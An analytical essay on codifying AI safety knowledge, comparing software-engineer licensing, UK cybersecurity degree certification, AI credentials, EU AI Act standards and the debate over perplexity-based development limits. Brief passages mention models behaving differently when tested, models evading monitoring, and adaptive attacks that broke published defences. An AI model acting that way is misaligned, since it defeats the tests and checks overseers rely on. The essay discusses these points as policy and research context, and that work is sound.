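Kaner wrote that engineers who had followed an official guide's recommended practices could use that as a defence in such a case. Engineers who had used a conflicting practice, even a much better one, would risk harsh criticism in court. A cautious engineer would therefore have a reason to choose the recommended practice over the better one.

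The same thing could happen in AI safety. Suppose a guide had recommended testing a model's defences against a fixed list of known attacks. A developer who instead used the time to try attacks adapted to each defence, as Nasr, Carlini and colleagues did, would have tested the defences better but been in a weaker legal position for not following the guide.

However, most departures from a guide are probably not improvements. A programmer may skip a code review just to meet a deadline. Kaner's argument matters most where the recommended practices are disputed, as Kaner believed they were in software testing.

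Kaner proposed a public record of disagreement as protection, and urged engineers to send in their objections even if the editors ignored them. Judges and juries who knew of the controversy, Kaner argued, would be less likely to assume that the guide contained the best thinking in the profession. The editor of an AI safety guide could help by recording how well supported each practice is and which alternatives competent people use.

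### The case for a licence

Phil Laplante, a professor of software engineering, wrote against licensing as late as 2005 but later came to support it. In *Licensing Professional Software Engineers*, Laplante (2014) credits the change partly to a history of medical licensing in the United States, which had raised many of the same disputes. By then Laplante chaired the committee that wrote a national software exam, and so had a stake in the exam's success.

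Laplante (2011) imagines a hot-pizza vending machine in the slides *Safe and Secure Software Systems and the Role Professional Licensure*. A young entrepreneur with no formal education wrote its software in a basement, and a company bought the prototype. A fault in the original code makes the machine explode, badly burning two people. Laplante accepts that licensing doesn't prevent every failure, since licensed doctors still kill patients through malpractice. But a licence shows that an engineer is at least minimally competent, and people who can lose their livelihood over a decision tend to make it more carefully.

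Laplante suggested asking four questions to identify the software that matters. Could a malfunction directly injure someone? Does the software put a person's or company's assets at unusual risk? Could it expose identifying information illegally? Could it do any of these things through its interactions with other systems? The last question is the hardest to apply, because a program that is harmless by itself can set off a failure several systems away, and Laplante thought that judges and juries might have to decide how far responsibility extends. For a general-purpose model that users connect to their own tools, the answer to all four questions could easily be yes, even if the developer never learned what those tools were.

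Parnas (2021), in *Software Engineering*, makes a stronger case for compulsory licences, comparing programmers with electricians, who in many places need a licence to rewire someone else's house because bad wiring causes fires. Bad software can also kill, and Parnas points to the design of the Boeing 737 MAX, which investigators and others have blamed for two crashes. Parnas thinks licensing would achieve little without laws that reserve certain work for licensed people. He also expects some employers to object, because licensed engineers are supposed to put public safety before their employer's profit. That duty could be one of the main benefits of licensing for an engineer under pressure to approve a dangerous product.

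Yet Parnas thinks that attempts to write a body of knowledge for software engineering are "doomed to fail", because the knowledge is vast, much of it soon becomes irrelevant, and developers disagree about which parts matter. Parnas would instead list the capabilities a practitioner must have. For example, a candidate might have to carry out a hazard analysis rather than define one. This is probably a better test of an engineer, but people would still have to agree on the list. Parnas acknowledges that they haven't, and that accreditation and licensing bodies can't do their jobs until they do.

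### The national exam

Texas began licensing software engineers in 1998 based on their experience. About ten years later, its licensing board joined the National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) and two parts of IEEE in proposing a national exam to the National Council of Examiners for Engineering and Surveying (NCEES), which develops exams for the state boards.

*A Principles and Practices Exam Specification to Support Software Engineering Licensure* (Laplante, Kalinowski and Thornton, 2012) describes how the content of a licensing exam for software engineers was chosen. A survey went to 4,386 working email addresses and received 323 completed responses, a rate of about 7%. Respondents scored 48 items of knowledge from 0 to 4 by how important each was for a newly licensed engineer who had to protect the public. The 44 items that averaged at least 2.5 passed. The committee added one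 borderline item and planned an eight-hour, open-book exam with 80 multiple-choice questions, 12 of them on safety, security and privacy.

The survey partly answers Knight and Leveson's doubt that people could agree on what to include. But respondents rated how important each item was, not how well any method worked. Laplante and colleagues also acknowledge that opponents of licensing may have declined to take part. Public safety was the reason for the licence, but 85% of the questions were about other subjects, such as design and testing, which also affect safety.

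Twelve people took the first software exam in April 2013, and six passed. The first five sittings drew 81 candidates, according to NCEES. About 900,000 software engineers worked in the United States in 2008, according to official figures in Laplante's slides. NCEES reviews any exam that attracts fewer than 50 first-time candidates in two consecutive sittings. In February 2018 its board decided to discontinue the software exam after April 2019.

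Tim Miller, the council's director of exam services, gave two reasons why few people took the exam in NSPE's *NCEES Ends Software Engineering PE Exam* (2018). Candidates had to pass a general engineering exam first, and if software graduates weren't taking that exam, they were unlikely to take the software one. It was also hard to attract candidates if the state boards weren't regulating the profession. Laplante had written in 2014 that 40 states required certain software engineers to be licensed. If so, either the rules covered very few people or very few boards enforced them.

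The exemptions can't fully explain why so few software engineers took the licensing exam, because they also covered engineers in other fields. In April 2017, 317 people took the chemical engineering exam for the first time, compared with 15 for software. Chemical engineers had an established route to a licence, whereas most software engineers had built careers without a licence and had little to gain from getting one.

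All this is evidence about demand and the law, but it is almost no evidence about whether the exam tested the right knowledge. A perfect exam could have failed for lack of candidates, and many thousands of people would have taken even a poor one if states had required a licence from everyone who wrote software for pumps or aircraft. Researchers would have had to compare software by licensed and unlicensed engineers to find out whether the knowledge protected the public, and 81 candidates were far too few for that. The exam's failure also left Kaner's prediction about licensing and malpractice largely untested.

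### Certified degrees in cybersecurity

The UK gave CyBOK, its guide to cybersecurity knowledge, much weaker official force. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), a government body, uses it to certify university degrees in the subject. Graduates of other degrees may still work in cybersecurity. Universities can still teach the subject without the certificate, but they go without a mark of quality that might attract students and employers.

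The NCSC's earlier scheme for certifying degrees used a list of professional skills. Nautiyal, Rashid and colleagues explain in *The UK's Cyber Security Degree Certification Programme* (2020) that a general degree had to cover at least nine groups of skills, and that specialised degrees had difficulty qualifying. The NCSC switched to CyBOK to give universities more freedom. The researchers turned each knowledge area into a tree, with broad topics branching into details, so that a university could show which topics its modules taught.

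To have a broad master's degree certified, a university must match at least 84 taught credits, out of a typical 120, to CyBOK's knowledge areas, but it doesn't have to cover every area. A course on securing telephone networks and one on investigating computer crime can therefore both qualify, although their graduates will know different things. This would suit AI safety, where someone who audits hiring systems and a car engineer need different training. A licensing exam with one set of questions for everyone can't be as flexible.

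Parnas recommends capabilities because they would leave academics free to choose what they teach, yet the NCSC moved from skills to knowledge for a similar reason. This difference may come mainly from how broad each list was. Both approaches still require judgement. For example, CyBOK doesn't cover how to write rules for Snort, a tool that detects attacks on a network, so a university has to match that skill to the broader topic of detecting misuse.

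The assessment covers teaching staff, exams and dissertations as well as topics. Of 22 master's degrees in the first round under CyBOK, two passed immediately, 14 passed after correcting minor problems and six failed. A university that doesn't meet the standard can change a module and apply again, but a person who fails a licensing exam can't legally do the work reserved for licence holders until they pass.

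In November 2025 the NCSC listed 91 certified or provisionally certified courses, each with an expiry date. This gives universities a regular reason to update their courses, while most American licences gave engineers no similar reason to update their knowledge. The NCSC also uses the guide to describe commercial training courses it has checked, according to its page *Cyber Security Body of Knowledge (CyBOK)*. The guide is used much more widely than the American exam was, although this doesn't show that graduates of certified courses make computers more secure.

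Certifying degrees also avoids most of the problem Kaner described. A lawyer could still quote CyBOK in court, but in certification it describes what a course teaches, so a graduate who uses a newer method isn't breaking the terms of a licence.

### AI credentials

People who work on AI can earn certificates but not a licence. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) considers how to improve AI assurance, which means checking whether AI systems are trustworthy and work as intended. It describes the quality of existing certifications as difficult to judge, and says that no organisation accredited by UKAS, the national accreditation body, issued any of them. It also warns that certifying assurance methods might imply a consensus that doesn't exist.

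The government responded by starting with ethics and skills. In June 2026 it launched a consortium led by BCS, Britain's chartered institute for IT. According to BCS's *Government launches new consortium to build trust in AI*, the consortium has an initial year to develop a voluntary code of ethics and a skills framework, and to work out what information assurance providers need from their clients. Professional registration may follow. BCS's deputy president has called for the whole AI industry to professionalise (O'Sullivan, 2026, *AI industry needs to 'professionalise'*). BCS is itself a professional body and could gain members from such a change, as ACM's Council suspected the engineering bodies would.

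The IAPP, an association best known for its privacy work, published its own skills framework in September 2026. In *AI Governance Skills Framework*, Casovan presents it as an attempt to establish who AI governance professionals are and what they should know. Credentials for related jobs were already on sale.

ISACA's *What is covered on the AAIA exam?* outlines an exam for auditors. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Trusted AI Safety Expert (TAISE) Certificate* describes a course and exam for people who manage or secure AI systems in organisations.

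| | Advanced in AI Audit (AAIA) | Trusted AI Safety Expert (TAISE) |
|---|---|---|
| Issued by | ISACA, an association for IT auditors and related professions | Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, with Northeastern University |
| Open to | At its launch in 2025, holders of certain audit and accounting qualifications | Anyone who buys the course |
| Exam | 90 questions | 60 multiple-choice questions, with 80% needed to pass |
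| Subjects | AI operations (46%), governance and risk (33%), auditing tools and techniques (21%) | Ten equally weighted modules, including AI design, ethics, compliance, cloud security and privacy |
| Parts with "safety" in the title | None | One module out of ten, shared with security |

AI safety has no agreed body of knowledge to test, so the Cloud Security Alliance draws on published frameworks, including the risk management framework from NIST (the US standards institute) and MITRE ATLAS (a catalogue of attacks on AI systems). ISACA tests audit methods, data management, incident response and the supervision of AI systems. Much of this would be useful to an auditor checking hiring software, but less of it would help someone judge whether a model behaves differently when it is being tested, because neither organization's published outline mentions alignment, dangerous-capability evaluations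 or safety cases.

The share of the exams devoted to safety depends on how safety is defined. Under Harding and Kirk-Giannini's Safety Conception, material on privacy, bias and security could count whenever it aims to reduce harm, and both exams contain a good deal of it. Judged by titles alone, the share is at most 10%.

Voluntary certificates succeed only if most practitioners and employers accept them, as Knight and Leveson observed of earlier attempts in software. The exam for the title "Trusted AI Safety Expert" is online, unsupervised and open-book, according to Theimer (2025) in *Introducing TAISE*. Six of its 60 questions come from the module on security and safety. A candidate could get all six wrong and still pass by answering 48 of the other 54 correctly.

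## Whether to codify AI safety now or wait

The ACM opposed licensing software engineers partly because it thought licences were premature, and critics can make the same objection to codifying AI safety today. A reference written now will describe methods that may not last two years. But waiting for the methods to settle would leave engineers, buyers and judges without a reference, and nobody knows for how long.

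### The argument for waiting

People who would rather wait can argue as follows:

1. A code fixes the practice of the time when its editors wrote it.
2. Practice in AI is changing fast, so a code will soon be out of date.
3. Early choices are hard to undo.
4. A weak standard gives false assurance, because people trust whatever has passed it.

Computing thresholds illustrate how a code can lock in the practice of its time. In 2023 a White House executive order, which President Trump revoked in 2025, required developers to report on models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. No known model had then used that many. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models released in 2026 used fewer, including some that advanced the frontier. Developers had learned to get more out of each operation,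 so a rule based on that threshold would now miss many of the most capable models.

Editors could avoid this by writing down principles and leaving out numbers, much as the software engineering guide leaves out programming languages. But it is hard to know which parts will last. An editor in 2020 might have recommended MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam on academic subjects, as a lasting measure of what models know. Scores rose from 43.9% that year to about 90% in 2025, and companies then stopped reporting them (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). The advice to "test the model against attackers who adapt to its defences" would probably have aged better, but that was harder to see in 2020.

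The evidence on whether people can undo early choices is mixed. The software engineering guide absorbed agile methods, but slowly. Legislators can act faster. The European Commission proposed delaying parts of the EU's AI Act in November 2025, and the European Parliament adopted the change in June 2026, but they mostly changed the dates. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026), the legal scholar Raposo, who thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, calls the changes more cosmetic than real. If Raposo is right, a legislature that reopens a law may still leave the law's main choices alone, perhaps because companies and officials have already prepared for them.

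False assurance is the most serious of the four worries. If a standard had accepted the original tests of the defences that Nasr, Carlini and colleagues later broke, it would have certified defences that didn't work. Companies already describe their own models as safe without a standard, but buyers are less likely to discount a certificate than a company's claims about its own product. A standard therefore needs better evidence than a company's announcement does.

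### METR's figures and the pace of committees

How much the speed of change matters depends on how long a code takes to write and revise. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, written for METR, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) measured models' time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would take, at which the model succeeds 50% of the time. On METR's largely software tasks, the time horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months. It was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on newer, harder tasks.

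At that rate, the time horizon grows by a factor of 2^(t/3.6) in t months. The table shows this factor for the time that various processes take.

| Process | Months | Growth in task length over that time |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI | 9 | 6 times |
| From publication of ISO/PAS 8800 to the decision to revise it | 14 | 15 times |
| The EU's delay to its rules on high-risk uses | 16 | 22 times |
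| Updating an American licensing exam | 36 | 1,000 times |
| From the EU's request for AI standards to November 2026 | 42 | 3,000 times |
| ISO's usual interval between reviews of an International Standard | 60 | 100,000 times |

These figures are illustrations, not forecasts or historical records. Progress was slower when some of these processes began, and small errors in the rate compound over long periods. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives a doubling time of four months for METR's original results, which would mean about 500-fold growth in three years instead of 1,000-fold. Even at that rate, the tasks would take a person almost seven years of full-time work, and researchers would struggle to assemble a set of them to test models on.

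The table also measures what models can do, not how people keep them safe. Keeping a purchasing agent away from the company's bank account works equally well whether the agent can handle an hour's work or a week's. Advice on testing goes out of date much faster. A March 2025 standard for testing agents on tasks of up to an hour would have covered roughly what the best models could do. By November 2026, it would have left out most of the tasks in which an agent could go wrong for a long time without supervision.

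AI doesn't yet seem able to keep the tests up to date by itself. METR asked models to design new evaluations, but according to Newsroom America, METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. People still have to do much of this work while the systems they test improve quickly.

This weakens the case for waiting as well as the case for acting. Anyone who proposes to wait until AI practice settles should be able to say roughly when that will be. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the top score on its index of capabilities grew almost twice as fast over two years as over the previous two, with the change around April 2024. If the pace keeps increasing, waiting for stability could mean never writing anything. A supporter of waiting could set a condition instead of a date, such as adding a method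 to a standard only after outside attackers have failed to break it on two successive generations of models.

### The argument for acting now

The case for codifying AI safety now has four parts. People already use AI systems in important jobs. Regulators and courts need something to judge those systems against. If there is no public account of AI safety, company practice becomes the default. And when people write down what they know, they find out what is missing.

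AI is widely used, so people need to know how to use it safely, but that need doesn't mean the knowledge exists. An employer who ranks job applicants with software may need a proven test of fairness even if none exists. Some useful advice is already available, though, and a manager who must decide this week whether an AI agent may pay invoices would benefit from knowing how to restrict its access. The need is a good reason to publish what people already know, but not to require methods whose value nobody has established.

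Writing York's Body of Knowledge exposed gaps in it. But a research agenda could expose gaps without codifying anything, and a standard can also hide them, as IEC 61508 did with its integrity levels for software. A document exposes gaps only if its editors leave a visible place for them.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows one way to publish conclusions that rest on private evidence. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, because publishing it could help other AI developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, and it listed the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. An editor could add a similar list to each entry in a guide, so that readers know which claims they can check. But outsiders would still have little chance to correct a public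 body of knowledge that relies on private evidence.

### Harmonised standards and the "state of the art"

European law is the best current test of whether regulators need a reference, because it already requires companies to apply knowledge that committees are still writing down.

The AI Act states its requirements in general terms. For example, it classes software that ranks job applicants as high-risk and requires risk management, data governance and human oversight. The Commission asks the European standards organisations to turn these requirements into detailed technical standards. Committees draft the standards, and national standards bodies comment and vote. If the Commission accepts the result, it lists the standard in the EU's Official Journal as a harmonised standard with legal effect.

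A company that follows a listed standard gets a presumption of conformity, which means authorities assume that its product meets the requirements the standard covers unless they have evidence otherwise. The company may use another method, but it then has to show that the method satisfies the law. The Commission lists a particular edition of a standard in the Official Journal, so a revised edition doesn't give this presumption until the Commission lists it too.

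Article 8 of the Act also requires companies to take account of the "state of the art". The Commission defined this for the standards organisations as "a developed stage of technical capability at a given time", based on consolidated findings of science, technology and experience, that people accept as good practice (quoted in Gipiškis, San Joaquin et al., 2024, *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures*). It doesn't necessarily include the latest research if that is still experimental.

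This is close to the software engineers' idea of generally accepted knowledge. By this definition, the state of the art for leading developers probably includes red teaming but excludes many interpretability methods. The standard also changes over time, so an employer's software could satisfy the duty one year and no longer satisfy it two years later, even if neither the software nor the wording of the law had changed.

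The duty weakens the case for waiting. Even without an agreed account, a judge or regulator may have to decide what the state of the art was on a certain date. They would probably rely on expert witnesses and whatever documents they could find, including the developers' own. Supporters of waiting can reply that experts and judges at least consider the facts of one case, whereas a bad standard affects every case until somebody replaces it.

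The table shows how far the EU had got by late 2026.

| Part of the system | Original date | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Harmonised standards | April 2025 | Still in development |
| Code of practice for general-purpose models | May 2025 | Published in July 2025 |
| Enforcement of the rules on general-purpose models | August 2026 | The Commission's AI Office gained its powers on 2 August 2026 |
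| Rules for high-risk uses, such as hiring | August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Rules for high-risk AI in products that other EU safety laws cover | August 2027 | August 2028 |

*EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026) reports the new dates for high-risk systems, and *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve* (Mills, 2026) gives the date for the AI Office. The obligations on high-risk systems stayed the same. The Act already applies in part and will take full effect in 2028, according to the European Parliament's timeline, *AI Act* (2025, last updated October 2026).

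The delay was partly because the standards were late. The Commission asked for them in May 2023, and the original deadline gave the committees less than two years. This supports the case for waiting, because even experts with an official request and a deadline couldn't write down the field's knowledge on time. But if the law had kept its original date, companies would have had to meet general requirements with no agreed way to do so.

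The committees' choices also need outside scrutiny. In November 2026, the European Ombudsman called on the Commission to make the process more open (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). A company that must follow a standard, or a job applicant who depends on it for protection, can't easily challenge an early choice without knowing who made it and why.

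Independent experts drafted the code of practice for general-purpose models in about nine months. Like the standards, it was late, but only by about ten weeks. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Developers sign it voluntarily and can then use it to show that they comply with the Act until a harmonised standard is available. The Commission and the member states' AI Board accepted it for this purpose in August 2025. Most leading American developers signed it that summer, though Meta refused and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

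The code is therefore quick to write, but companies can easily decline to sign it. A company that declines still has to obey the Act, and the AI Office then has to assess that company's own methods. The Office can usefully compare those methods with the code, which supports the claim that regulators benefit from an early reference even when it doesn't bind everyone.

### Company practice as the default

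In the United States, AI companies have supplied much of the content. On 29 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary safety commitments. According to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*, they agreed to four layers of oversight, including internal and external audits and scrutiny by company boards. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms less favourably as an instruction to press ahead, project optimism and "police yourselves".

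Voluntary commitments can later become rules. Open Magazine reports that the White House was considering making the framework binding. If it does so before anyone publishes an independent account, officials will probably start from what the six companies already do.

Company practice isn't necessarily bad. These companies have more experience of training large models than anyone else, and a public committee would need to consult them. Committees can also end up writing companies' habits into a standard, as Ray suspected the software engineers had done with those of defence contractors. A public account lets other people object to a practice and see how the editors respond. An early account that only copied what companies do would lose that advantage and make their practice look more authoritative.

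### The dispute over perplexity

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed a shared measure of AI progress before any public standard for one existed. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argued that AI developers should use perplexity to compare their progress and inform shared safety standards. Developers would agree on common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and would not cross each limit until people could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough.

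Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen. The model reads the text one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word, and assigns probabilities to what might come next. If p₁, p₂ and so on are the probabilities it gave to the tokens that actually came next, then over N tokens:

L = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N

perplexity = e^L

L is the model's loss, or log-perplexity, and lower is better. If the probabilities are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the loss is about 1.39 and the perplexity is 4, so the model is as uncertain on average as if it were choosing between four equally likely tokens. KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026), a German report on the proposal, gives a log-perplexity of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 on a set of OpenAI's internal source code. If OpenAI used natural logarithms, as researchers usually do, the perplexity is about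 2.7.

A measure like this has advantages for a standard. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that it has remained useful while many benchmarks have become obsolete, and that better scores have accompanied advances in reasoning, mathematics and cybersecurity. It also tracks what training achieves instead of how much computing power was used, so it would avoid the problem with the 2023 threshold.

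Kaplan replied in December that loss is "an excellent research tool" but has three drawbacks as a limit. One is that it covers only pretraining, when a model learns from a large body of text, and not reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese report on the reply, gives Kaplan's figures for four OpenAI models on Anthropic's internal measure of overall capability. GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137, while o3 scored 149. A limit on loss could therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3.

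*OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), a post on the blog Don't Worry About the Vase, uses a graph published by OpenAI to make a similar point. GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differed little in pretraining, although they came out almost three years apart. A limit set just below GPT-4's loss in 2023 might have allowed most of OpenAI's progress until late 2025. Pretraining has since improved quickly again, so the same limit would now have a much larger effect.

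Kaplan also argues that companies could easily evade a limit by changing the training in ways that worsen the loss but leave the model as capable as before. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives an extreme example. A model that never produced the letter Z could still be very capable, but it would assign zero probability to any token containing a Z, and a single such token in the test would make its perplexity infinite. An auditor would easily spot that trick, but subtler versions could be hard to distinguish from an honest change in method.

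The third drawback is that a limit meant to allow more time for safety work could make models harder to keep safe. If companies can't improve pretraining, they will put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce behaviour that people didn't intend. Anthropic has thousands of training environments for this stage, and according to 凤凰网, the company has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents.

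Larsen and colleagues accept much of this and would still adopt the limit. They think it would slow development, that people would notice the worst evasion, and that companies could treat the first version as a baseline and amend it. They also worry that companies would keep discovering better training methods without using them. If a company then broke the agreement or the limit rose, models could improve very suddenly. Larsen and colleagues would therefore prefer a version that also limits the build-up of unused methods.

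The two sides are closer than the dispute suggests, since both treat perplexity as a useful but incomplete measure. Pachocki had already acknowledged that it ignores progress outside pretraining, is hard to compare between companies, and doesn't translate directly into specific abilities. Kaplan would keep it, but would also track a finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Kaplan's figures are convincing evidence against a limit based on perplexity alone, but Pachocki didn't propose such a limit.

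Their remaining disagreement is partly about whether people would amend an imperfect measure after adopting it. Larsen and colleagues rely on such amendments, but they point out that Pachocki names nobody to judge whether a company has complied. That judge could also collect evidence of evasion and propose changes. Without one, each company would have to agree to tighten a rule that restricts it, and the first version might last a long time. OpenAI's leaders expect limits to change. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, reports that the limits could loosen as confidence in safety methods grows. An amendment process would also need to let people tighten them if that confidence fell.

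Even before the dispute ends, an editor could write a guide that defines perplexity, explains how to calculate it, and lists the ways it can mislead. The editor would need much stronger evidence to tell developers to stop training at a particular value.

### Forms that people can revise

Codification covers documents, some much easier to revise than others. The table compares six, roughly from easiest to hardest.

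| Form | How people revise it | Which reasons for waiting it weakens | What a regulator or court gets from it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glossary | An editor changes a definition | False assurance, because it doesn't endorse any method; difficulty of undoing choices | Agreed terms, but no test of good practice |
| Catalogue of methods marked by strength of evidence | An editor changes one entry or its mark | All four, if someone keeps it up to date | A record of what people knew and how well supported it was |
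| Technical report | A committee publishes a new edition | Difficulty of undoing choices, because nobody has to comply | Expert background |
| Provisional specification | A committee must review, convert or withdraw it after a set time | Difficulty of undoing choices | Provisions to check work against, with a warning that they may change |
| Goal-based standard | Developers change their methods while the goals stay the same | Fixing current practice; speed of change | A goal, and an argument to assess |
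| Prescriptive standard | A committee agrees new requirements, and companies then change their tools and training | None | Specific requirements that an assessor can check |

The order has exceptions. A glossary can become hard to change once laws and contracts use its definitions, and a small committee could revise a prescriptive standard quickly if few companies used it. But the forms that are easiest to revise usually give courts the least guidance, which explains much of the disagreement about timing. People who fear outdated rules often have a prescriptive standard in mind, while many of the benefits of acting early would come from a glossary or a catalogue.

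Gipiškis and colleagues wrote a catalogue of this kind for general-purpose AI. It lists sources of risk and measures for managing them, and labels some of the measures "Experimental". They treat knowledge of the risks as part of the state of the art, even where measures against them are still at the research stage. They describe each measure without saying when to use it, so that regulators can decide that separately. They also put the catalogue in the public domain, so a standards committee can copy and change entries without asking permission.

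This separation makes it easier to be honest about weak evidence. An editor can describe sparse autoencoders without recommending them, then change the label if a better trial appears. But a single "experimental" label is rather coarse, because a method that has survived several attacks by outsiders deserves more trust than one that only its inventors have tested. Readers, including lawyers, may also treat a method's place in the catalogue as an endorsement whatever its label, so editors should state in each entry what a good result would not show.

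Technical reports and provisional specifications are a compromise between codifying now and waiting. ISO and IEC chose a technical report for AI in safety functions, and ISO chose a publicly available specification, or PAS, for AI in cars. A PAS lasts three years, and ISO can extend it once, for up to three more. ISO must then turn it into another kind of document or withdraw it. A fixed end date makes it less likely that an early mistake will remain because nobody reviewed it. Three years is still a long time at the pace of AI progress METR has measured, so even a provisional specification should avoid numbers that depend on what current models can do.

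A goal-based standard can also handle change, by requiring an argument for safety, usually a safety case, and letting developers choose the methods. This could suit AI, because a better test could replace an older one without a new edition of the standard. But somebody has to judge the argument. *Towards Assessing Necessary Competence* (Holloway and Johnson, 2014) describes a common criticism that regulators would need to know every method a company might use and be able to evaluate arguments like a philosopher or logician.

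Holloway and Johnson found this plausible but untested, and proposed experiments to check it, though they doubted that enough regulators would ever take part. They suspected that aviation regulators could assess whether a system complied with current standards but couldn't judge which of several arguments for the same conclusion was strongest. If they're right and the same is true for AI, a goal-based standard would reduce the risk of outdated methods but increase the risk of false assurance, because a persuasive company could get a weak argument past an assessor.

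Prescriptive requirements still make sense for some parts of AI safety. A rule that only staff may edit a purchasing agent's list of approved accounts is easy to check and doesn't depend on how capable the model is. For attacks on a model, a standard could set the goal that testers must adapt their attacks to the defences, and refer them to a catalogue of current techniques. The catalogue's editors could then update it every few months, while committees would rarely have to revise the standard.

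The catalogue's editors would need steady funding for this, which the AI Safety Landscape never had. They could give each entry a date after which it lapses unless someone reviews it. Fast-moving topics, such as tests for evaluation awareness, might need a review every six months, and advice on restricting access might need one every few years. If the funding ran out, readers would see that an entry had lapsed and know to look for something newer.
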